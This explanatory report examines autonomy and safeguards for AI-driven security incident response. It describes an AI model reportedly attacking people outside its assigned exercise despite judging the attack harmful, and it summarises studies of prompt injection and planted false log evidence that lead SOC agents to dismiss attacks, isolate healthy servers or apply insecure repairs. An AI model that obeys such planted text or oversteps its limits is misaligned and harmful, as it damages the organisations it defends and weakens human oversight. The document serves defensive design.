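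For these reasons, $p$ should come from the outcomes of recent alerts of the same kind on the same kind of device. Microsoft's measured precision is closer to this than a model's reported confidence, but a customer would want the figure for its own machines.

### Costs nobody has measured

Estimates of $C$ are usually worse than estimates of $p$. In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) built a containment threshold around the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. They compared containment with passive monitoring, not with asking a person. Under their rule, the software should act when the probability of an attack exceeds the cost of containment divided by the expected loss from doing nothing. They put the cost at $15 million and calculated the expected loss by multiplying a simulated loss of $92.58 million by a 73.9% chance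 that the attack would succeed, which gave a threshold of 21.9%.

The $15 million is the ransom that Caesars reportedly paid, not the cost of disconnecting systems. MGM refused to pay and shut down its own servers. Hossain and Calboreanu report that this shutdown stopped reservations, room keys and slot machines and led to losses of more than $100 million. The model therefore counts the damage from a real containment as the cost of an attack, and uses a ransom as the cost of containment.

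The probability of attack that justifies a shutdown depends heavily on the assumed cost of containment. The threshold would be 7.3% if containment cost $5 million and 51.1% if it cost $35 million. By the paper's calculation, a single strong alert raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 38%, which would trigger a shutdown at the lower cost but not the higher one. A shutdown at 38% would more likely than not be a response to a false alarm.

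The starting figure of 2% is questionable too. Elsewhere the paper estimates 0.84 damaging attacks a year, which is about a 0.23% chance of an attack on any given day if each lasts one day. With that starting figure, the same alert would raise the probability to only about 6.5%, and the software would keep monitoring. Hossain and Calboreanu do list the fixed containment cost among their model's limitations.

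Older estimates tend to include the cost of an analyst's time but not the cost of an outage. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) put the cost of each false alarm at a flat $80. In its example of one attack a month on one machine, the monthly cost was $480 if the attack was contained within a minute and $12,905 if containment took ten minutes. The steep rise with delay is a useful warning about $l$, but the $80 figure doesn't help estimate $C$, because a false alarm that isolates a server costs whatever the server was earning.

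Rough figures are often good enough, however. If isolating the laptop cost anywhere between $250 and $1,000 in disruption, the threshold would stay between 1% and 4.5%, which any decent alert exceeds. For the database, a range of $100,000 to $400,000 moves the threshold from 67% to 89%. Security teams should therefore focus on estimating costs for systems where the plausible range could change the decision, and they can skip the calculation for many office machines.

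### Losses that fall on different people

The formula adds all losses together as if one person bore them. In a company, the security team gets the blame for a missed attack, while the sales department loses orders when the software isolates the database. If either chose the threshold alone, the security team would have a reason to set it too low and a sales manager would have a reason to set it too high.

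Vendors have an incentive to set cautious thresholds, because a wrongful isolation is a visible failure of the product, whereas a missed attack may never be traced to the threshold. This might help explain why Microsoft requires 99% before isolating a workstation, although the invented laptop values justify acting at 2%. A vendor also has to choose a threshold without knowing how much harm a wrongful isolation or a missed attack would do to each customer, and some workstations control factory equipment or sit in operating theatres.

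Some of the people harmed by an automatic action have no part in the decision. If a hospital's software isolates a booking system, patients miss appointments, and a dollar figure for $C$ may cover the lost fees but not the delayed treatment. An organisation can assign a high dollar value to such harm or exclude the system from automatic action, which is easier to explain to patients.

### How far to widen autonomy

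Axelsson recounts that researchers proposed in 1988 that intrusion detection systems should become autonomous enough to respond without supervision. They thought this still needed much research, and Axelsson agreed in 1999.

The main argument today for more autonomy is speed. *Securing AI Agents 101* (2026), from ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, says that AI-driven attack and defence both operate at a speed and scale beyond human intervention. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026), who runs the autonomous defence vendor Sevii, wants to take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can find and repair damage at machine speed. A successful attack can cause huge losses. TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them* reports that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover left the carmaker with a £485 million loss.

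Microsoft is already expanding what its software does on its own. Another of its November announcements, also titled *Ignite 2026* (2026), introduces vulnerability shielding, which protects machines with known flaws until their owners install a patch. The feature is in preview and on by default, and during an attack it applies controls without human approval. Microsoft argues that attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, while organisations often need days or weeks to patch it. It also says that a record 1,413 flaws were disclosed in October 2026.

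Speed is a good argument that $l$ is large, but it doesn't make $C$ small or $p$ high. Vulnerability shielding is a fairly good candidate for autonomy because Microsoft designed it to choose the narrowest protection that works and apply it temporarily. If it works as described, a mistake might block one feature of a database. The same attackers and deadlines would not justify taking the whole database offline on weak evidence.

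In *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Durbin (2026) is "extremely skeptical" of products that promise to clean up a company's security unattended. Durbin points out that very few organisations can guarantee their data and that models become less accurate over time. The payroll server's outdated inventory record is an example of the first problem, and Canale's drifting threshold is an example of the second. A human reviewer who relies on the same inventory will make the same mistake as the software. Human review therefore helps most when the reviewer can find out something the software can't, for example by phoning the person who runs the server.

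Two further objections are harder to express as costs. *Autonomous Red vs Blue Teaming*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, warns that a technically correct action can still put an organisation in breach of regulatory guidance if nobody can explain it to a regulator. This risk is greater with an opaque model than with a short playbook. The other objection is that attackers can manufacture evidence. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that attackers could in certain conditions turn automatic response against the defender. In that situation, the attacker may have intended the software to calculate a high $p$.

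*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that people remain necessary when a response may interrupt legitimate services or when the evidence is too weak to justify automatic enforcement. These conditions correspond to a high $C$ and a low $p$. They omit $l$, so they would leave the decision about an important server to a person even while ransomware was destroying it.

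Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases with high confidence and a small blast radius, meaning how much of the organisation a wrong action could disrupt. The evidence supports starting there, though acting on an ordinary laptop does not require very high confidence. Neither does ending a suspicious session, since a mistake delays the user by a few minutes. A company should add servers one at a time, after their owners have estimated what an outage would cost and the SOC has measured how long a person takes to respond. For a system like the order database, a company may benefit more from having an analyst who can respond within minutes at night than from letting the software do more on its own.

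## Checking each proposed action outside the model

An organisation that lets software isolate laptops but not databases has to enforce that distinction every time the software acts. When an AI model chooses the actions, the organisation can use a policy check, which is software outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each action the model proposes. The model can't send commands directly to the firewall or the EDR software. It submits requests to the policy check, which passes on only those that meet the organisation's rules. Putting the same rules in the model's instructions would be simpler, but the model might not follow them.

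### Why the model can't enforce its own limits

Models misjudge ordinary alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems search replayed records from company networks for evidence, then decide whether an alert belongs to an attack. Every approach tested missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The systems were more likely to dismiss a real attack when a search returned no records, although missing records may only mean nobody collected them.

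Attackers also write part of what the model reads. A web server logs the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives, and a sign-in log keeps every attempted username. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker chooses all of this text. An attacker's request can therefore include a message that the victim's own logging system delivers to the model investigating the attack.

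A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model can't do so reliably because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C gives this explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

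The post also passes on the principle that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would prevent a SOC agent from containing anything, because attackers can write to so many of the logs it reads. A policy check is a compromise that still lets the agent propose containment, but makes the decision also depend on records that the attacker can't easily change.

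A model may also take actions that it judges to be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a July test at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked people who had no part in its assigned exercise. In simulated replays, the model often continued the attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it described the attack as harmful to real people. The test was a hacking exercise, not incident response, but the result is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own assurance that an action is safe.

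### From log entry to verdict

Agent-Lock, the checking program that Addington designed, treats the agent as an untrusted operator. It first cleans the evidence, then checks the individual request (the plan-level stage), and finally checks the request against the agent's earlier actions. For example, an agent might be investigating the alert from the Saturday-night upgrade, where an administrator's remote-control tool looks like malware.

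Before the agent reads a log entry, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises anything that looks like an instruction in the fields outsiders can fill in, such as an email's subject line. It also labels each field with its origin, so later steps can distinguish a record made by the EDR software from text a website visitor typed. The labels are probably more useful than the cleaning, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in ways the cleaning may not catch.

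To isolate the server, the agent has to fill in a form with fixed fields for the type of action, the target, a justification, a risk level, the supporting evidence and a plan for undoing the action. Each piece of evidence needs its source, a reference to the log record and a confidence score. Agent-Lock rejects a form with a missing field or the wrong kind of value.

Agent-Lock then looks up facts that the alert doesn't contain:

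| Record | What it holds | A mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | How critical each machine is, and who owns it | Isolating a domain controller |
| Identities | Which accounts belong to executives, administrators or automated services | Disabling the account that runs the nightly backup |
| Operating times | Business hours, maintenance windows and periods when nobody may make changes | Shutting down a busy server during trading hours |
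| Approved changes | Who approved a piece of work, on which machines, and which actions it allows | Isolating a server in the middle of its upgrade |

For the Saturday upgrade, the last record would show that someone had scheduled the work, and a rule could send the request to a person. The asset record is a copy of the company's inventory that Agent-Lock refreshes every hour. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from this record as a core asset. The isolation template discussed earlier has the opposite default.

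High-impact actions also need evidence from a trusted source. Agent-Lock gives each combination of source and field a trust score $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and updates it after every incident:

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,\tau+\eta\,y.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the evidence turned out to be good and 0 if bad, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the score changes. With $\eta=0.1$, one bad result would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.81. If the threshold were 0.85, evidence from that source would no longer justify a high-impact action.

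Scores can also rise. At the same rate, 15 good results in a row would raise a score from 0.3 to above 0.85. An attacker might raise a log field's score by sending a series of obvious, genuine attacks through it, then plant false evidence there. Addington proves that learning the scores can't weaken the separate rule for core assets, but the proof doesn't cover other machines. An organisation could cap the score of any field that outsiders can write to.

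The third stage limits the number of disruptive actions per machine and account over a period of time. It also sends a request to a person if the agent has taken more than three medium-risk actions in under a minute. Addington illustrates the danger with an agent that kills the monitoring program on a machine and then changes the machine's access rules. As printed, the three-action rule counts only medium-risk actions, but the paper's sample form rates isolating a machine as high-risk. A company that wanted to prevent software from isolating its six web servers one after another would have to extend the rule to count high-risk actions.

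The last rule concerns reachability. Agent-Lock keeps a map of the connections the SOC needs, such as those to the log collectors, the EDR management server and the sign-in service, and blocks any sequence of actions that would cut one of them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports the kind of mistake this rule should catch. When the defending agents in that trial blocked a machine's traffic, they also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so they could no longer see what was happening on it.

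Agent-Lock then returns one of three verdicts: allow, escalate or block. If it allows the action, it carries it out and records the result. If it escalates, it pages a person (see the next section). If it blocks the action, it returns an error to the agent, which can propose something else.

### What the guarantee for core assets covers

Addington proves that no executed action can disrupt a core asset. Let $A_D$ be the set of disruptive actions, such as isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user's access or changing access rules. Agent-Lock blocks an action $a$ whenever

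$$a\in A_D\ \text{ and }\ \text{target}(a)\ \text{is a core asset}.$$

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The inventory labels every core asset correctly, and Agent-Lock treats unknown machines as core assets.
- The tools that carry out an allowed action do exactly what Agent-Lock expects, with no further side effects.
- The attacker can manipulate at most one log record that the agent uses in a single decision, and can't change Agent-Lock's code or the asset records.

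The rule does not use the logs, so a false log entry can change what the agent proposes but not whether the rule allows a given action. The guarantee for core assets would therefore hold even if the attacker manipulated a thousand log records, and the limit of one record adds nothing to their protection. The limit matters more for rules that depend on evidence.

The other conditions are much harder to meet. The payroll server that the inventory still lists as a test machine violates the first condition, even with no attacker involved. Anyone who can edit the inventory can violate the third.

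The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the inventory lists a router as an ordinary device, but the domain controller is behind it. Isolating the router cuts off the domain controller without naming it as the target. The reachability rule is meant to catch such cases, but it needs an accurate map of the network.

The sample code in the paper is also narrower than the formal rule, since it protects core assets only from isolation and shutdown. Another sample rule checks only the first item of evidence and takes its source from the form the agent filled in. A deceived agent could copy a claim from a browser name and credit it to the EDR software. The form includes a reference to the log record, so a more careful implementation would fetch the record and read the source there.

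### The test on 50 synthetic cases

Addington built 50 synthetic incidents and ran each one five times. The network traffic came from a public dataset of attacks on connected devices, and Addington added invented details to make the records resemble SOC alerts. Twenty incidents were clear threats, 15 were harmless anomalies, 10 contained prompt injections, and 5 used forged logs to make the company's own machines look responsible. The agent ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model.

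| Result | Agent alone | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out on a clear threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on injections and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions refused | – | – | 6% |

A violation is a destructive or incorrect action that the agent carried out. The zero violation counts are useful because the success rate was 94%, whereas a check that refused every request would also have had no violations. The check added an average of 54 milliseconds, while the model took between two and five seconds to answer.

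The form check removed few violations, because a harmful request can be well formed. Most of the improvement came from checking requests against the organisation's records and the origin of the evidence.

These experiments tested only the plan-level stage, not the cleaning, the quotas or the reachability rule. The sample is also small, with 15 distinct cases in each group. Repeating each case five times shows whether the agent behaves consistently, but it doesn't add new situations. Zero failures in 15 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The synthetic inventory was presumably correct, and the test didn't include the outdated records that cause so much trouble in real companies. Addington lists stale records, long sequences of actions and reconstructed real incidents as the next things to test.

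### Attackers on protected machines

The rule that prevents software from isolating a healthy domain controller also prevents it from isolating a compromised one, so an attacker who reaches a core asset like this avoids automatic containment. Attackers already want to control domain controllers, and an intruder who controls one can do some of the worst damage.

As published, Agent-Lock blocks such a request, returns an error to the agent and logs the refusal, but it doesn't page anyone. An organisation would do better to escalate these requests to a person, who would then learn at once that a core asset may be compromised. Meanwhile, the software could take steps that don't affect the core asset, such as blocking the attacker's outside address or isolating the laptop the intruder came from.

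Treating unknown machines as core assets protects the company's forgotten servers, but it has a similar drawback. If an intruder plugs a laptop into the office network, the laptop won't be in the inventory, so Agent-Lock will protect it from isolation too. A company could vary the rule for unknown machines by where they connect, allowing automatic isolation on the guest wireless network but not in the server room.

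A less strict approach scores the options instead of forbidding any. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that ranks containment options by their compliance with policy and their effect on the business, and sends high-risk actions to a person. Ranking can distinguish between two permitted actions that a yes-or-no rule would treat alike. But if strong evidence can outweigh the disruption of isolating a domain controller, an attacker can try to supply that evidence. The system should therefore rank only the actions that the fixed prohibitions allow.

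### Choosing from a closed list

Agent-Lock judges requests after the agent makes them, but another approach is to limit which requests the model can make. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose model can choose only from a closed list of intents. It can block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a custom script for which the system already has a template. Three of the four researchers work at Clone Systems, the company where they built the system.

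To block an address, the model selects that intent and supplies the address; it never writes commands itself. A central manager checks that the address has a valid format and inserts it into a prewritten firewall command for Windows, Linux or macOS. A small program on the target machine then confirms that the command uses an approved tool and contains no characters that could add a second command. The manager also limits how many actions it sends in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target.

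The model has no command line, so it can't get around a ban on isolation by writing its own firewall rule. The custom script is the weakest item on the list because its safety depends entirely on how much the template allows. The list also leaves out repairs such as installing a patch or restoring an old configuration. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours containment and other repairs would need a longer list or a person's approval.

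A closed list limits which kinds of action the model can take, but not where it can take them. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) proposes a controller for networks of connected devices that also picks from pre-approved templates. Its choice depends on the device's role and importance as well as the risk score, so the same evidence could lead to different actions on a lamp and a medical device. A company could similarly combine a closed list with Agent-Lock's lookups.

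### Filtering what the model reads

Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter between the logs and the model, built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening a language model's inputs and outputs. The filter uses a language model to judge whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions from an attacker. If it finds instructions, it blocks the entry from reaching the main model. A second filter checks the main model's answer for personal data and network details.

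To test the system, the researchers took 200 prompts from public collections of jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and hid them in realistic log entries. They disguised 50 of the prompts further, for example with lookalike letters. Without the filter, the model recognised 25.0% of the 200 prompts as injections. With the filter, the share rose to 94.5%, and the system wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

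The median time per call rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds. An entry that passes both filters needs three model calls in sequence, one for each filter and one for the answer, and the researchers ran everything on a single Apple computer. Better hardware would shorten the delay but would not reduce the number of calls. Agent-Lock's check takes 54 milliseconds because it looks up records and applies rules without calling a model.

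To save time, the researchers had a smaller model screen each entry first and pass only suspicious ones to the full filter. This cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but the share of injections caught fell to 58.0%. Having the full filter check every entry the small model had labelled harmless brought the share back to 95.0%, but required more model calls than before. A simple program that looked for known disguises worked better as a first step. It caught all 50 disguised prompts with no false alarms and no model calls, though it can't recognise an injection written in plain language.

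A 94.5% catch rate is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give an attacker about a 68% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and this may help the attacker. Ten of the 11 misses came from one of the public collections, so an attacker who learned which kind of prompt gets through could send more of that kind.

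The filter also gives attackers a way to hide evidence. The main model never receives blocked entries, so an attacker could add an obvious injection to the traffic of a real attack and have the filter remove the record. To prevent this, the system should treat every blocked entry as an alert, since few legitimate visitors have a reason to write instructions to a security model.

### How planted evidence turns a responder against its owner

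A prompt injection can work without containing an instruction. Pandey and Bhujang tested four classes of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Neither direct orders to ignore earlier instructions nor text made to look encoded ever got the model to label a malicious log entry as harmless. Text that falsely claimed to come from a senior member of the SOC succeeded 68% of the time without defences. Text that imitated the structure of the log system's own output was most effective when the model wrote a summary, succeeding 96% of the time.

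In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues planted false evidence for agents that diagnose and repair faults in software systems. An attacker with no special access caused errors on a public website so that the error logs contained a plausible but wrong explanation of the fault and a suggested repair that would have weakened the system's security. In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents chose the attacker's repair 90% of the time.

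The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In just over half of those trials, the agent recognised the text as malicious. It had no such reason to suspect false evidence, because its job was to follow the evidence. GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to deceive than GPT-4o, and current models may be harder still. But training a model to ignore instructions in its data won't necessarily help it resist convincing false evidence.

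In a SOC, the same method can turn containment against the organisation. An intruder on a clerk's laptop could plant records that make the finance server appear to communicate with a criminal group. The agent would then propose isolating a healthy server while the intruder stayed on the laptop. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) classifies attacks on AI-assisted investigations by their aims, which include suppressing true evidence, fabricating evidence, blaming the wrong person or event, and discrediting the tool. A few wrongful containments might persuade a company to switch off its automatic response, which would help an attacker planning a larger attack.

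A perfect syntax check doesn't prevent this. The request to isolate the finance server names a permitted action and a real machine, and cites an existing log record as evidence. The check can confirm that the target is a valid address, but not that the machine at that address is compromised. If the requests to isolate the laptop and the server have the same form, a check that considers only form will accept both or reject both.

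The live trials by Koutidis and colleagues show the difference. They sent 54 alerts from three simulated attacks to the system, and the model proposed 41 actions. In the password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, including once when the alert contained an injection. In the other two attacks it never proposed the expected action against the expected target:

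- When a program gave the attacker remote control of a machine, the model chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The value wasn't a process number, so the manager would have rejected it.
- When the attacker used a stolen account, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

The researchers conclude that their design contained both failures, which is true in a limited sense. The manager would have rejected the first target only because it had the wrong format, and would have accepted the number of some other running process. In the stolen-account case, the model's choice was on the permitted list, but the attacker could have used the account again from another address. All 41 actions waited for manual approval, so the trials didn't test automatic mode.

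Checking the origin of evidence addresses the problem more directly. When Addington turned off the trust scores, eight of ten injections succeeded. With the scores on, none did, because the supporting text came from a field that visitors control. The eight successes are hard to reconcile with the main results. They would amount to at least 53% of the 15 cases with injections or forged logs, yet the form check alone had a violation rate of only 18% on those cases. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is believable.

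Tracking the origin of evidence also becomes harder as an investigation continues. *StateFence* (2026) examines how poisoned evidence corrupts an agent's intermediate conclusions, such as an alert's urgency or a summary of events, before it makes its final decision. If the agent reads a false claim in a web log, includes it in a summary and later cites the summary, the claim appears to come from the agent's own notes. To prevent this, the system would have to give each summary the trust score of its least trusted source.

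Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the attacker's text before the agent reads the log. Their defence finds the parts of the log that outsiders can fill in and replaces the contents with neutral labels, such as a numbered user. They report that this blocks the attacks without making the agent worse at diagnosing faults, because text from outsiders rarely helps explain why a server has failed.

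In security, text written by an attacker can be the evidence. When someone attacks a website through a search box, for example, the evidence is the text in the box. A SOC could have a conventional detector read the original text and give the model only the label and the detector's verdict, but then the model couldn't notice an attack that the detector missed. For important actions, the SOC could instead require a second piece of evidence from a source that the suspected attacker can't write to, such as the EDR software on the finance server itself.

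### Attacks that persuade the agent to do nothing

A policy check examines only the actions an agent proposes, so it can't catch an attack that persuades the agent to propose none. Pandey and Bhujang found that limiting the model to a few fixed answers reduced the average success of their attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. Planted text can still influence which of those answers the model chooses. When the model had to pick one of three prewritten recommendations, false claims of authority still made it recommend no action on 20% of malicious entries. When the model labelled log entries, the same class of attack succeeded 33% of the time with fixed answers, compared with 15% when the researchers only marked the log text as untrusted.

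The remedy is to treat dismissing an alert as an action that needs its own check. Pandey and Bhujang propose letting a model recommend inaction only when a program can verify the supporting evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* proposes a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and that has a separate model context challenge the decision before dismissing it. Both ideas would create more work for people, since fewer alerts would close automatically.

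*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of the model and the rules. In its system for protecting the software in cars, a fixed playbook sets the core steps of the response. A language model can add steps, preferably ones that gather evidence or confirm a repair, but it can't remove any, so planted text can't cause it to leave out a core step. The protection is incomplete because a model also decides how strong the response should be, and it can choose no response.

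A guard checks every step in the plan, whether it came from the playbook or the model. It verifies that the goal is on an approved list, the action suits that goal, all the evidence came from authenticated sources, and the action writes only to trusted places. A separate model also judges whether the action suits the goal. It can turn an approval into a refusal but not the reverse, so deceiving it can't make the guard more permissive. The source check can still let through untrusted text, because a company's own web server is an authenticated source and its logs contain whatever visitors typed.

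The arrangement gives up some of the flexibility that makes a model attractive, and the playbook can be wrong in all the ways fixed rules can. If the guard refuses a step, the system plans again and raises the strength of the response by at least one level, which would be risky in an office network. After the guard correctly refuses to isolate a healthy server, the system might propose something more disruptive, which the guard would also have to catch. Petrovic and colleagues measured only how well the system finds flaws in car software, where adding the model raised the share it found from 34% to about 70%. They conclude that the system never commits an unsafe action without approval, but they designed it to work this way and did not test whether it does.

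## Human approval and its limits

When a policy check escalates a request, it pauses the action and pages a person. Someone paged at three in the morning may know nothing about the incident, so their decision depends heavily on what the request contains.

### What the approver needs to see

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a reference architecture for AI agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs a company's applications across many machines. A gateway holds each call that needs approval. An engineer then sees who requested the call, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of what would change. The paper reports no measurements, so the design is untested.

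A SOC could require the same items. Here is an invented request to isolate the order database:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asks | The SOC's agent, working on incident 4417 |
| Why | The server appears to be running ransomware |
| Exact action and target | Isolate server ORD-DB-01, keeping only its link to the security service |
| Evidence | Two EDR records of mass file changes, and one web log entry that an outsider could have written |
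| Expected disruption | Online orders stop, at about $50,000 an hour by the sales department's estimate |
| Preview | 212 open connections would close, 3 of them to the payment provider |
| If nobody answers | The request passes to the deputy at 02:20 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends showing approvers how easily an action can be undone and giving them a button to modify it. An approver could then, for example, block a server's outside traffic but leave its internal connections open. The policy check would have to examine the modified action as well.

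The agent's stated reason is the least reliable item in an approval request, because a deceived agent may write a persuasive one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver for the company's coding agent. Its designers removed the agent's own messages from the approver's input so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. A human approver probably needs some explanation, but the screen should separate it from records that the policy check fetched itself.

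Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a request matter. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into the report. The final request, to send the report to the auditor, looks harmless. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

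| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions and took twice as long as with the short description. The participants weren't security analysts, so a SOC's approvers might do better.

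The same trap could occur in a SOC. A deceived agent adds the payment provider's address to a block list, then asks to apply "block list 12" to the firewall. The request looks routine unless the screen shows what the agent added earlier.

### Tying approval to one exact call

Podala Narasimha's gateway binds each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. The gateway can recompute the hash just before the call runs and refuse the call if it doesn't match the approved one.

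The architecture assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent. Without the hash, such an agent could get approval to isolate a clerk's laptop and then send the command with the finance server as the target.

The hash doesn't stop the agent from reusing an approval for the same call. Isolating the order database produces the same hash on Monday and Friday, although the server may be healthy by Friday. Approvals therefore also expire. The gateway should mark each one as used, or the agent could repeat the call until the approval expires.

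A hash protects only what is in the call. If the call names "block list 12", the agent could change the list after approval without changing the hash, so the arguments should include the addresses themselves. Similarly, a request to isolate a machine should use a permanent device identifier, because the network might give the machine's address to another device.

### Approval by action and environment

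Podala Narasimha makes the need for approval depend on the type of action and the environment in which it happens. Engineers build software in development, test changes in staging and serve customers from production.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read logs) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
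| Act (restart an application) | Automatic | Notify a person | Approval |
| Destroy (delete something) | Approval | Approval | Forbidden |

In security response, an agent can search logs and draft a containment plan freely, while isolating a machine needs more control and wiping one needs the most. Wiping a machine also destroys evidence that investigators may want.

The columns are harder to transfer. Almost every machine in an office is in production, including the clerk's laptop, so a SOC that copied the table would need approval for almost every isolation. Containment, unlike a restart, often can't wait for an engineer. Under the table's rules, the 128-second response at QNET would have had to wait for a person to approve it.

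A SOC could set approval rules by class of target instead of by environment. Isolation might be automatic for office laptops, need approval for servers whose owners expect an outage to be costly, and always need approval for core assets. The class would come from the inventory, so outdated records could put a target in the wrong class.

The architecture's sample policy also differs from its table. The table makes restarts in development automatic, but the policy has no rule that allows a restart outside production, so the gateway would refuse them. This error is on the safe side for application management, but in a SOC the same gap would leave infected laptops on the network.

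### When nobody answers

The system needs a default for when the approver is unavailable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause and that the screen show this default in advance. Pausing works well when delay does little harm, but during a spreading attack it gives the intruder more time.

Passing an unanswered request to a deputy keeps the decision with a person. If the primary approvers don't respond, Splunk's SOAR platform sends the request to a second group and then to executives. If they don't respond either, the request expires. Each group gets the full response time, and Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* explains how customers set that time by severity. Three ten-minute deadlines add up to half an hour, slightly longer than the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data needed to reach a second machine. For a fast attack,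 the system should send the request to all three groups at once.

The third default is to act. Sophos, which runs an outsourced SOC, lets a customer authorise Sophos staff to contain a threat if none of the customer's contacts answers the phone. Because people at Sophos still make that decision, the arrangement is more like giving a deputy wide authority than letting software act when nobody responds.

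Software could also act for a limited time, such as by isolating the order database for 30 minutes while it keeps trying to reach a person. If downtime costs $50,000 an hour, an unnecessary isolation would cost about $25,000, provided it ended as planned. But ending the isolation while ransomware is still running would let the damage resume, so the system should check for new evidence before the time runs out.

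Which default is best depends on the attack and the target:

- If ransomware is spreading between office laptops, the software should act, and usually shouldn't have asked.
- If an attacker is encrypting a file server, temporary isolation limits both the damage and the cost of a mistake.
- If weak evidence points to a critical service, such as a hospital's booking system, the request should go quickly to a deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the software should leave the service running and take narrower steps, such as blocking the suspected attacker's outside address.

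Strong evidence can change the last of these. Once ransomware is destroying the booking system, leaving it connected no longer protects the service.

Attackers can exploit whichever default applies when nobody answers an approval request. If the system does nothing, they have a reason to attack at night, when the approver is likely to be asleep. If it acts without approval, they can plant evidence at night and let the company take its own server offline. An organisation with important servers therefore needs a deputy approver who is awake at night, whichever default it chooses.

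A small setting can also let a playbook continue without approval when nobody answers the request. *Creating a playbook with approval links and timeout handling*, a post on Google Cloud's security forum, describes a playbook that treats an unanswered request as a failed step, skips it and continues. Its author therefore adds separate branches for approved, declined and timed-out requests. Without those branches, the playbook could proceed to isolation after a request times out.

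### Whether approvers really decide

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers would presumably also be less likely to refuse a mistaken action if refusing required a written reason and approving took only a click.

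The best evidence from security work is a trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 security analysts each judged 25 reported emails. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdict and explanation, and a control group of 52 saw neither. The third group saw the emails in the AI's order but didn't know the AI had ordered them. Bono planted two false verdicts in each set, marking one harmless email "malicious" and one malicious email "not malicious."

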